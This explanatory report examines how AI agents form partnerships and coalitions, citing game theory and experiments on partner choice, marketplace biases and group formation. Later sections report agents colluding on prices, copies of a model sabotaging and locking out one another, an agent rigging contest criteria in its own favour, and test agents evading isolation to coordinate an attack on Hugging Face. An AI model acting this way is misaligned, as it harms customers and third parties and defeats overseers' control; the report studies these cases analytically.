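Coalitions grow most easily when the gains rise as the coalition gets larger. Suppose a coalition of *n* agents earns n² dollars a day. Three agents earn $9, or $3 each, and four earn $16, or $4 each, so the three have reason to welcome a fourth. Lloyd Shapley called games convex when an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it, and he expected coalitions to snowball in such games. The core of a convex game always contains at least one way to split the earnings, so the full coalition can hold together. AI agents might make similar gains if each member's data improved everyone's work. The gains would level off once the members' data added little new, or once coordinating the members took more effort than it saved.

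Late joiners must also receive enough of the gain. An agent that could earn $1 a day alone will refuse to become the fourth member if the three founders offer it less than that, even though its membership would add $7 a day. Founders competing for a fixed prize have a stronger reason to exclude newcomers, as Riker predicted.

A coalition that offers its members little can still grow if agents would do worse outside it. Suppose each of the ten spreadsheet-cleaning agents from earlier earns $1 a day from every other agent it can trade work with. Some of them form a coalition that charges each member 50 cents a day and forbids members to deal with outsiders.

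| Members so far | An outsider earns by joining | By staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.50 | $5 |
| 5 | $4.50 | $4 |
| 7 | $6.50 | $2 |
| 9 | $8.50 | $0 |

The coalition attracts no other agents until it has five members, and then it attracts all of them. The last agent to join pays the fee and ends up with $8.50, less than the $9 each agent earned before the coalition existed. The coalition creates no value and need not contain the best agent. Without the ban on outside deals, agents would lose nothing by staying out, and the coalition would not snowball.

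Credible promises are probably the condition that AI agents could change most. Platforms can already hold a payment and release it when a job is done, and similar software could divide a coalition's income by a formula that no member can alter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, treats commitment as a main research area because agents that could cooperate often fail to when they can't make credible promises or threats. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows how agents could make such promises by letting each other read their code. Each player submits a program, which can cooperate if the other player's program is identical and refuse otherwise. If both submit this program, they cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally gain by cheating.

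Language-model agents are harder to inspect. A partner can't see inside a closed model, and even someone who had the model's weights could not use them to verify a promise. An agent could show a partner the ordinary program that controls its payments, but this would not bind its operator to keep the same model or to do careful work. Agents that run on the same model may find it easier to cooperate, because each can expect the others to reason much as it does. This could help copies of a leading agent, but it could equally help weaker agents that share a model.

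A binding split of the gains also has to last. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies when players who can make binding agreements all end up in a single coalition, and it assumes that each division of the gains is fixed at signing. According to the paper, letting members renegotiate would probably change the results about whether that coalition forms. AI agents' relative strengths can change with every model release, so a split that was fair at signing may soon look unfair to the members that have improved most. The agreement will hold only if those members can't leave or force a new one.

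Commitment can also work against the strongest agent. Among agents 3, 7, 11 and 20, the three weaker ones leave agent 20 in place only because they expect that agent 11 would then turn on the other two. If agent 11 could bind itself not to do that, the three could expel agent 20 and divide its share. Payment software that lets a leader reassure its partners could therefore also help its rivals unite against it.

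## How language-model agents choose partners

A language-model agent chooses a partner mostly from what it reads about the candidates, which may include a name, the underlying model, a role description, a sales pitch, a rating or a count of past customers. Any of these cues can decide the choice. Partners will gather around the most capable agent only if the cues that influence their choices also reflect capability.

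Earlier artificial agents had less information about potential partners. In 2020, Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents that chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma based on how the candidates had recently behaved. The agents learned to work with cooperators and retaliate against cheats, so partner choice supported cooperation. But they differed only in how willing they were to cooperate, so the experiment could not show whether a population gathers around its most able member.

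### Networks grown from sales pitches

Zhang and Krishnamurthy of Cornell University ran the most direct test so far. Their agents faced problems that none could solve from its own information. In the question-answering task, each question came with five passages from a story, and each agent received one. In the debate task, agents argued over questions such as whether language apps can make a learner fluent, and each agent again received a fifth of the evidence. Every population had two types of agent, which differed in model, role or both.

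A network started with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and grew for 100 steps. Each step went as follows.

1. An administrator, the software that ran the experiment, arranged three meetings. In a quarter of steps a new agent contacted existing ones, in another quarter existing agents contacted a new one, and in the rest existing agents contacted one another.
2. In each meeting, the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it.
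3. The receiver accepted or refused. If it accepted, it set the link's three weights (text, rounds and reasoning effort).
4. The software scaled the weights so that every step added the same total amount of communication.

The paper describes these as networks of 100 agents, but new agents arrive in only half the steps, so a typical network would end with about 54. Because of the scaling in the last step, the agents can divide a step's communication among the senders but can't reduce the total. When a new agent makes all three contacts, it gets credit for all of that step's communication even if only one receiver accepts.

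To find out which type was more central, Zhang and Krishnamurthy calculated an influence ratio:

influence of a type = communication it sends / communication it receives

If type R sends 60 percent of all communication and receives 40 percent, its influence is the ratio of the two, 1.5, and the other type, B, has an influence of 0.67. The ratio measures how one-sided a type's links are, so a type can score high without being a hub. A type that sent 10 percent of the communication and received 5 percent would score 2 while taking little part in the network.

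The administrator's choice of senders matters a lot, because it depends on past communication. The chance that a sender drawn from the existing agents is of type R is

(communication sent by R + 1.5 × number of R agents) / (communication sent by all + 1.5 × number of agents)

Under the paper's rule, past communication counts for nearly four times as much as the number of agents after 100 steps. If receivers treat both types alike, each type ends up sending about half of the communication, but the rule magnifies any preference the receivers have. Suppose R's share of the communication is 4 percentage points higher than its share of the meetings. If the administrator drew both types equally often, R would send 54 percent of the communication. Under the paper's rule, sending more also brings R more meetings, so its share settles at about 60 percent.

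Within a type, the administrator picks agents at random, so a popular agent increases the exposure of every agent of its type. The protocol can therefore produce a snowball around a model or a role, but it has no such mechanism for a single agent. Some individual agents still ended up with far more links than others, which the paper contrasts with a random graph. A random graph is a somewhat weak baseline, because older agents in a growing network have had more time to collect links.

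### Why the lead stops growing

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of communication settles at a fixed level. Let Θ stand for type R's current shares of sent and received communication, and let F(Θ) be the shares it can expect in the next step. After *t* steps, one more step changes Θ by

(R's shares in the new step − Θ) / (t + 1)

Each step therefore changes the shares less than the one before, and they converge to a point where Θ = F(Θ). The proof makes three assumptions.

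- No step can add more than a fixed amount of communication. The scaling ensures this.
- What a type can expect next depends only on its current shares. It must not matter, for example, which of its agents are popular.
- There is only one resting point, and the shares move towards it from any starting position.

The third assumption bears on snowballing. If there is only one resting point, a type that gets an early lead by luck will lose it, and a type that receivers really prefer will gain a lasting but limited lead. The paper gives a condition that guarantees a single resting point, but the experiments don't seem to meet it, because the paper's formula requires the weight on the number of agents to be above 6 and the weight was 1.5. There may still be only one resting point, as there is in the example with the 4-point bias. The theory predicted the shares in the simulated networks with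 an average error of 10 to 11 percent for the two pairs of models that Zhang and Krishnamurthy checked.

### Better models and better roles

When the two types of agent differed only in their model, the stronger model usually had more influence (capability-aligned concentration). This was true of Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter one. Closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also generally had more influence than the open models paired with them. The gap varied between tasks, even for the same pair.

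It is less clear how the agents recognised the stronger model. The receiver's instructions named the model behind each pitch, so an agent may have favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash because it argued better or because its name sounded newer. "Stronger" here meant newer or larger, not better at the task. Hiding the names would show how much of the preference came from the pitches alone.

An agent's role could matter more than its model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy first gave every agent the same model and varied only the instructions. Explainers had more influence than verifiers, analysts told to be comprehensive more than selective ones, and agents that argued for a claim more than agents that argued against it. The researchers then gave the less influential role in each pair the better model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other role Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The more influential role generally kept its lead.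 Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this capability-misaligned concentration a glass-ceiling effect.

This may be partly because the receiver was instructed to judge which agent was more reliable by how persuasive, representative and confident its pitch was. Sounding confident is easier for an explainer than for a verifier, whose job is to raise doubts. Receivers instructed to look for evidence of past accuracy might have chosen differently.

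The position of the unreliable agents affected the whole network's answers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the central type was reliable, the share of agents with a correct answer rose and the share that repeated invented claims fell. The opposite happened when the central type was unreliable. All agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference in reliability came from their roles and information.

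In a last experiment, the researchers weakened the central role by cutting what it could send to the other one:

new weight = old weight − β, or zero if that is negative

where a larger β means a deeper cut. When the central role was the less reliable one, larger cuts modestly raised the share of correct answers in question answering and improved the quality of the debate. When the central role was reliable, the same cuts gradually made both worse. An operator who limits a hub without first checking how accurate it is could therefore lower the accuracy of the whole network. The paper also recommends strengthening a reliable hub, but this experiment only ever weakened one, so the evidence for that advice is indirect.

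### What a description can do

The personality experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates the effect of wording better, because nothing else differed among the six candidates. The conscientious candidate received an average of 68.7 percent of choices across five kinds of task, but the results for each kind were much more lopsided.

| Task | Most chosen | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Creative ideas | open, 100% | none |
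| Strategic planning | conscientious, 97% | below 4% |
| Problem solving | conscientious, 97% | below 4% |
| Combining information | conscientious, 90% | at most 10% |
| Analysis | conscientious, 60% | anxious but vigilant, 37% |

The average would be lower if more of the tasks were creative. A marketplace with varied work might therefore have several hubs, each with a description that suits one kind of job. Pooling all the jobs would underestimate how concentrated partner choice was within each kind.

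In a second study of 225 trials, the recruiting agent also had a personality. Recruiters picked a candidate with their own personality 11 percent of the time, less than the 17 percent expected by chance, whereas people tend to associate with others like themselves. Conscientious recruiters chose a conscientious partner in 29 percent of trials, and otherwise mostly picked one that was vigilant or full of ideas. Recruiters seem to have looked for traits they lacked. If recruiters differ in personality, their choices will spread over more partners than if they are all alike.

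Across all 375 trials in both studies, no recruiter picked the agreeable candidate. Research on human teams gives no reason to avoid such a partner, since agreeable teams do slightly better on average. The wording of the candidate's profile may explain the result. Each profile included one drawback, and the agreeable candidate's was "reluctant to voice disagreement", which sounds like a serious fault in a colleague who is supposed to catch mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made every choice, so the results may be specific to that model. But if most recruiters in a marketplace ran on the same model, an agent could lose nearly all its work because of a single unlucky phrase.

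### When popularity is the only clue

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) tested how models choose partners when they know almost nothing about the candidates except their popularity. Each network grew from four members to 1,500. A newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members, with the number of connections each had, and picked two to five of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout each made the choices in separate networks.

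All four mostly picked the best-connected members in the sample. Their networks looked more like the result of always picking the most popular member, which corresponds to an exponent g far above 1, than like ordinary preferential attachment.

No member could take almost all the links, because each newcomer saw only a sample of the members. If one member got a link every time it appeared, it would have about 220 links by the time the network reached 1,500 members (15 percent of the population) with samples of 50, but only about 60 (4 percent) with samples of 10. The models' preference for popular members is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often newcomers see that member. A platform that always shows its most popular agent would remove this limit.

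The instructions described the agent as a new member of a social network and gave it no task, so it could choose partners only by their number of connections. Its choice of well-connected members therefore doesn't show a general preference for popularity. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added one personal attribute, such as age, religion or political orientation, the models no longer simply chose the best-connected members. They tended to choose members who shared the attribute, most strongly for political orientation, and the networks split into clusters.

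Some attributes also attracted links from members who lacked them. Members without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them, so graduates ended up with more links on average. A label such as the developer's name might similarly give every AI agent that carries it a small advantage, regardless of how well the agent works.

*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) found the same preference for well-connected members in networks of 200 members. The preference was stronger in newer models than in GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often linked to the single best-connected member, which produced star-shaped networks. GPT-3.5's choices were more varied, and when its output was made more random, its networks came close to the Barabási–Albert model.

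Papachristou and Yuan then gave the models profiles from real networks and had them choose new links for students on Facebook at three American colleges, phone users in Andorra and employees of a company. With this extra information, most of the models gave more weight to similarity than to popularity. For students at Caltech, for example, Llama 3's odds of choosing a candidate rose by about a third if the candidate was one standard deviation more popular, and elevenfold if one standard deviation more similar. In the company network, the models tended to link employees to people unlike them, mainly because they chose managers for subordinates. Popularity also mattered more there than in the other networks. Work for AI agents probably resembles the company network more than the college ones, since an agent usually looks for a partner that can do something for it.

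Agents can also copy each other's choices even when all candidates are equally good and equally well connected. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which every agent held one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory and received no reward for agreeing, but most models tended to adopt the more popular option.

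A majority grows if agents pick it more often than its current share. For example, if 60 of 100 agents hold an option and each agent that chooses again picks it 70 percent of the time, the majority will grow. De Marzo's team measured this tendency with a single number for each model, the majority force, and found that all ten models followed the same mathematical law as atoms lining up in a magnet. The law also predicts the group size above which agreement becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment.

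More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, which fits Papachristou and Yuan's finding that newer models respond more strongly to popularity. As models improve, popularity may therefore matter more when partners look alike. But these agents saw everyone's choice and had nothing to lose by following the majority, because the options were meaningless. When agents choose real partners, a partner's poor work gives later agents a reason to choose another.

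### Buying from a list

Agents on a marketplace usually know more about the candidates, but they also face long lists, advertising and sellers that answer at different speeds. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought on behalf of customers and service agents sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant searched for suitable businesses, questioned some of them, received offers and paid for one.

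Assistants strongly favored the offer that arrived first. They accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent of the time.

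Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the offers often differed in quality, so taking the first acceptable one could harm customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers ended up worse off with every model tested. The loss was 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads assistants to contact poorly matched businesses, some of which then make the first offer.

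This bias toward the first answer could make a fast agent's advantage snowball. A seller that wins jobs by answering first can spend the income on computing power and answer even faster, without getting any better at the work. The bias could also limit concentration if work reaches a hub faster than its operator can add copies of the agent, because the hub would then answer more slowly.

Position in the search results mattered much less in this market. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third one 57 to 67 percent of the time. The stronger models were also better at ignoring false claims of popularity. A restaurant that advertised "50,000+ satisfied customers" gained business from two small open models but very little from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

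Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found much stronger effects of position when the agent chose straight from the page. Their shopping agents saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to measure the effect of each. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1, which had treated the positions in the simulated market about equally, strongly favoured the first column here. The results probably differ because a buyer in the market had offers to compare before it paid, whereas the shopping agent had only the page.

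Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. The favourite position varied between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a later audit of shopping agents, also found a strong bias towards whatever comes first. All the shopping models that Allouah and colleagues tested now have successors, so an operator should measure the bias again for the models on its own platform.

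A well-known name did not guarantee sales. The agents never bought the Amazon Basics stapler. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two language models bought it about 25 percent of the time. The experiment did not put different names on the same product, so it can't isolate the effect of a name.

### How popularity and ranking combine

Reviews are probably the closest thing in the shopping experiment to an agent's record of past jobs. Allouah and colleagues measured the response to reviews the way an analyst would estimate g from a platform's logs, and found 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. When agents could also see prices and ratings, a product with ten times as many reviews as its rival sold between 2.6 and 5.5 times as often. Because all three estimates are below 1, a lead based only on reviews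 should shrink over time.

Ranking could reverse this. The same analysis measures the effect of a place in the top row and of an "Overall Pick" badge, which the platform uses to recommend a product. Suppose two products are identical except for their reviews, each sale adds the same number of reviews, and the platform gives the better row and the badge to the product with more reviews. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, these two advantages multiply the leader's sales by almost ten. If the leader has ten times as many reviews as its rival, it then sells about 26 times as often, so its share of the reviews grows.

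The lead eventually stops growing, because the row and the badge give the leader the same advantage however far ahead it is. Growth stops when the ratio of new sales between the two sellers equals the ratio of their existing reviews. That ratio is about 50 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4, about 90 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 1,200 to 1 for GPT-4.1. These figures are rough, because they extend the estimates well beyond the differences in the experiment. Still, they show how a platform can make one of two identical sellers dominant even though no buyer responds very strongly to popularity.

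Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales if it gained one of these advantages.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | about double | about double | 17% more |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% more | 65% more | 138% more |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | about a third more | 67% more | about a quarter more |
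| Twice as many reviews | 19% more | 37% more | 17% more |

Ratings strongly influence which seller an agent picks, which helps capable sellers if the ratings are accurate. If the spreadsheet marketplace turned success rates into stars, agent A's 85 percent would become 4.25 stars and its rivals' 80 percent would become 4. An agent choosing among A and eight rivals of equal price would pick A about 30 percent of the time if it responded like Claude Sonnet 4 and 50 percent of the time if it responded like GPT-4.1, compared with 11 percent by chance. A rival that got 4.25 stars through a lucky run would attract just as much work as A.

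Agents also sometimes overlook small advantages. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the better one in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29 percent. They made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

### The findings by cue

The table groups the evidence by the cue that agents followed and lists who would end up at the centre if that cue decided most choices.

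| Cue | What agents did | Who it puts at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Usually favoured stronger models when they saw the model's name (Zhang and Krishnamurthy); responded strongly to ratings but sometimes missed small gaps (Allouah and colleagues) | The most capable agent, if names and ratings are accurate |
| Popularity | Followed it closely when they knew little else (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert) and less than proportionally when they also saw prices and ratings (Allouah and colleagues) | An early leader |
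| Role or description | Preferred explainers even with a weaker model (Zhang and Krishnamurthy); matched personality words to the task (Wang and colleagues) | The agent whose text suits the job |
| Position in a list | Often favoured certain places on a page (Allouah and colleagues) but hardly at all when they could question sellers first (Bansal and colleagues) | Whichever agent the platform places there |
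| Speed of reply | Usually took the first offer (Bansal and colleagues) | The fastest agent |

Only the first cue leads directly to capability-aligned concentration. The others can still favour the most capable agent, for example if a platform ranks its list by tested accuracy or if good agents become popular early. There is less experimental evidence on what happens when cues conflict. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that receivers gave more weight to an agent's role than to its model, but those receivers saw no record of past accuracy. A clear record would probably count for more than a role, given how strongly shopping agents respond to ratings. This is a guess, however, and it may not hold for partners because, unlike products, they can write persuasive replies.

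A platform can test whether recruiters follow agents' descriptions or their records when the two conflict. It could swap the descriptions of two agents with different success rates in a random half of searches, leaving their ratings and list positions unchanged. If recruiters' choices follow the descriptions, the central agent owes its position in the network to how its description is worded. If recruiters still choose the agent with the better record, the platform can repeat the test with list positions and then with the number of past jobs. Each swap takes one line of code and a few hundred searches, and would give better evidence of what causes concentration on that platform than any index computed from its network.

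## Coalitions observed among AI agents

Members of a coalition choose each other as partners and also share their gains. Researchers were studying coalitions among artificial agents before language models could act as agents. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues found that agents trained by trial and error did not learn to form alliances in competitive games with several players until they could make contracts that the game enforced. In the same year, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues trained agents to negotiate over who would join a team and how to split its reward, and the agents agreed on splits close to the fair ones that cooperative game theory predicts. The agents in both studies learned from scratch inside a single game. Their behaviour is a poor guide to that of language-model agents, which start with general knowledge of teams and bargaining.

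### Small groups and a strong agent that leaves

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In this hedonic game, agents cared only about their own group, and a group of *k* agents was worth

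value = (average, over the three skills, of the group's best score) − 0.15 × k^1.3

and its members split this equally. The first part rewards a group for having one good member in each skill. The second is an assumed cost of coordination, which rises faster than the number of members.

In each round, the agents compared their groups with the alternatives, and one of them could move. A grouping was stable if no agent would rather join another group or work alone. If the agents had not reached a stable grouping after 30 rounds, the episode counted as unstable.

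The researchers compared several ways of asking the agents for their preferences, with 400 episodes for each. Their own procedure, Coalition-of-Thought, has five steps.

1. List what the members of each group can do.
2. Look for gaps and overlaps in their skills.
3. Estimate how well each group would do the task.
4. Estimate how much effort each group would spend on coordination.
5. State a preference.

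With this procedure, 73.2 percent of episodes ended in a stable grouping, compared with 58.4 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8 percent when agents only stated a preference. Agents using the procedure also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86 percent of the time, up from 64 percent. Stability fell as the population grew, from 82 percent with four agents to 57 percent with ten.

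However, the researchers judged stability by the agents' stated preferences, which conflict with the formula. The formula gives the strongest agent 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any group. The other five would also do better alone, so the only stable grouping is six agents working separately. Yet the groups had 2.1 members on average. The 73.2 percent therefore measures how often agents stopped asking to move, not how often they found the best group. The formula may be at fault, since agents that used the procedure also answered more questions correctly than agents that only stated a preference (81 percent against 72).

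The paper's mathematical guarantees need strong assumptions. One theorem says that a stable grouping exists and that agents can find it quickly, provided that three conditions hold:

- A more capable recruit is always worth at least as much to a group as a less capable one.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the groups.
- The agents' margin of error is less than half the smallest difference in value between any two groups they compare.

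The agents did not meet the third condition. Guo and colleagues put the smallest difference at about 0.08, which would require a margin below 0.04, but they measured margins of 0.14 to 0.22. Some differences are also much smaller than 0.08, such as the 0.003 change in the strongest agent's share if it swaps a certain Claude partner for a certain Llama one.

A second theorem allows for such errors and gives a minimum chance of stability, which the paper calculates as 35 percent. This minimum is the chance that agents answer consistently multiplied by the chance that consistent agents reach stability. The paper takes the second number, 90 percent, from the experiment. The theory alone gives only 38 percent, which would lower the minimum to less than 15 percent.

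An example in the paper's appendix is more relevant to snowballing. A strong agent produces 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25. Together they produce 0.63, or 0.32 each, because the weak agent adds no skill that the strong one lacks. So the weak agent wants to join the strong one, and the strong one wants to leave. If neither can refuse the other, the weak agent keeps following and the strong one keeps moving away. If the strong agent can refuse, both work alone, and no payment between them would change this, because they produce more in total apart (1.10) than together. A capable agent can therefore be everyone's first choice and still have no coalition if its followers bring nothing it lacks and it cannot serve them without dividing its output.

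The six agents in the main experiment did have different strengths. Populations that mixed the three models were less stable than populations of Claude agents alone (73 percent against 81) but answered more questions correctly (81 percent against 74). Agents therefore have a reason to look for partners with different skills, which need not lead them all to the same agent. Group size also depended on the formula's assumed penalty for coordination. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 shrank the average group from 2.1 members to 1.8. Capabilities stayed fixed throughout, so a successful group could not become stronger and attract more members.

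### Factions over a scarce resource

Agents that compete for something scarce might have more reason to take sides. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents competed for one or two units of a resource, such as computing power. Each round, an agent either requested a unit or held back. If there were enough units for all the agents that asked, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If too many asked, the system overloaded, and the agents that asked lost a point while the others gained one. Agents saw how many had asked in recent rounds, but they could not communicate and did not know who the others were.

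Agents that decide at random do fairly well in this game. If three agents compete for one unit and each asks for it a third of the time, the system overloads in 26 percent of rounds. With four agents and two units, the equivalent figure is 31 percent. The language models did much worse. Smaller ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded the system in 53.8 percent of rounds, and larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with the same information reason alike, so when one concludes that the resource will be free, the others do too. They caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models.

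The paper reports that three "tribes" emerged, but they are not coalitions. An algorithm sorted 154 agents from 43 runs by behaviour and labelled 42 aggressive, 38 conservative and 74 opportunistic. Two aggressive agents could come from different runs and never have met. The instructions may also have produced some of the types, since they described certain agents as cautious and preferring to stay home.

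There is no sign that the most capable agents dominated. The overload rate measures the whole system, so it can't show whether a stronger agent would beat a weaker one in the same game. Always asking was also a poor way to win, because an agent that did so would have lost a point in every overloaded round.

In a follow-up experiment, the agents did form groups, but only because the software included a rule for forming them. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used seven agents that ran on small, older models from three families. Each model forecast the next round's demand, and a number called the agent's disposition determined whether the agent tended to follow the forecast or do the opposite. Agents stayed in a group that did well, and otherwise moved to the group whose disposition was closest to their own.

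Within about the first 50 of 500 rounds, the agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. Disposition mattered more than model family in how they grouped, and one of the two OPT models consistently joined the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model. Neither group absorbed the other, and the split kept all seven agents from requesting the resource at once. The groups lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when the resource was scarce but raised it slightly when the resource was plentiful.

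When there was only one unit, the system overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, but the agents that followed their forecasts still won in 84 percent. Asking won only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload, so these agents must have won mostly by not asking. Capability doesn't explain their success. The three agents initially most inclined to follow their forecasts all ran on GPT-2 models, two of them on the smallest model in the experiment, while the largest model started on the opposite side. But Johnson assigned the starting dispositions, so this doesn't show how capability would matter if agents could choose their own strategies. The paper leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the built-in rule.

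On Moltbook, a social network for agents, groups formed without any such rule. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 50 communities about religion among 27,269 agents in the site's first days. The most notable, a parody-like faith called Crustafarianism, had 51 subscribers, or fewer than one agent in 500. The paper leaves open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training data. Subscribers to a forum share no gains, so these communities are at most loose groups.

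### Collusion and conflict between similar agents

Sellers that agree on a price share gains at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such a market, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals should push the price down to about 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

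Such an agreement gives each member a strong reason to cheat. Suppose three sellers charge 14 and share 30 customers equally, each earning 40. A seller that cut its price to 13 would get all 30 customers and earn 90, at least until the others responded. Sellers that reason alike may find it easier to avoid cheating, but they could also arrive at the same price separately, so the matching prices are weaker evidence of a coalition than the explicit agreement. Simpler programs that learn by trial and error have also kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

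The sellers had identical costs, so none began with an advantage. The agreement covered the whole market from early on, which left no other sellers to recruit. A better test of snowballing would start with two colluding sellers among eight and record whether the others joined, and whether they preferred to join the seller with the lowest costs.

Agents can also become rivals when their instructions conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

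How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the scenario 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. In some of the Mythos runs, an agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful.

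In several Mythos 5 runs, the three agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. Two agents could in theory have united against the third, as weaker members of human groups often do, but they would have had nothing to divide because the program could end up in only one language. The agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It was no more capable than the other two copies. A contest that appears to select the most capable agent can therefore select the one with the luckiest assignment, or the one that helped to write the rules.

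### The July 2026 group

The largest known case arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the group's main project, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI risks, investigated how the agents behaved.

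Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours 76 had. Many more arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches of agents, so the board grew partly because there were more newcomers. It also overtook a board that other agents had started about five hours earlier, though nobody has established why.

The main project grew even faster. When it began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them soon joined. Participation was about 20 percent until one agent showed that an important step worked, then rose steeply.

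Hundreds of agents may have reacted to the same news rather than to one another, although the pattern looks like snowballing. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 hoped to learn how their own work would be scored, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most therefore seem to have joined for what the project offered them. Other agents probably still had some influence, since at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

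The agents' similarity is another reason for caution, since about 95 percent of those involved ran on one unreleased OpenAI model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. If so, most of the agents could have joined within hours even if none had known how many others were taking part. Records of what each agent had read before it joined could help to distinguish this explanation from snowballing. If agents that had seen only the news joined as readily as agents that had also seen how many others were taking part, the number of participants probably made little difference.

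### Who led the group, and why

The agent that founded the board led it only briefly. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The successor's share of work assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, as others took over.

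The successor was still a hub, since even 5 percent is more than 25 times an equal share among 533 agents. Its influence also extended beyond the agents it wrote to, because they passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to it. But the successor's share fell by three-quarters in two days while the group was growing, and it would have risen if the group were snowballing around the successor.

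Differences in model ability probably explain little of this, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model. The successor's budget mattered more. OpenAI had set that budget in advance, so attracting followers could not increase it. Followers brought the successor labour and information, but it would still have to stop when its budget ran out.

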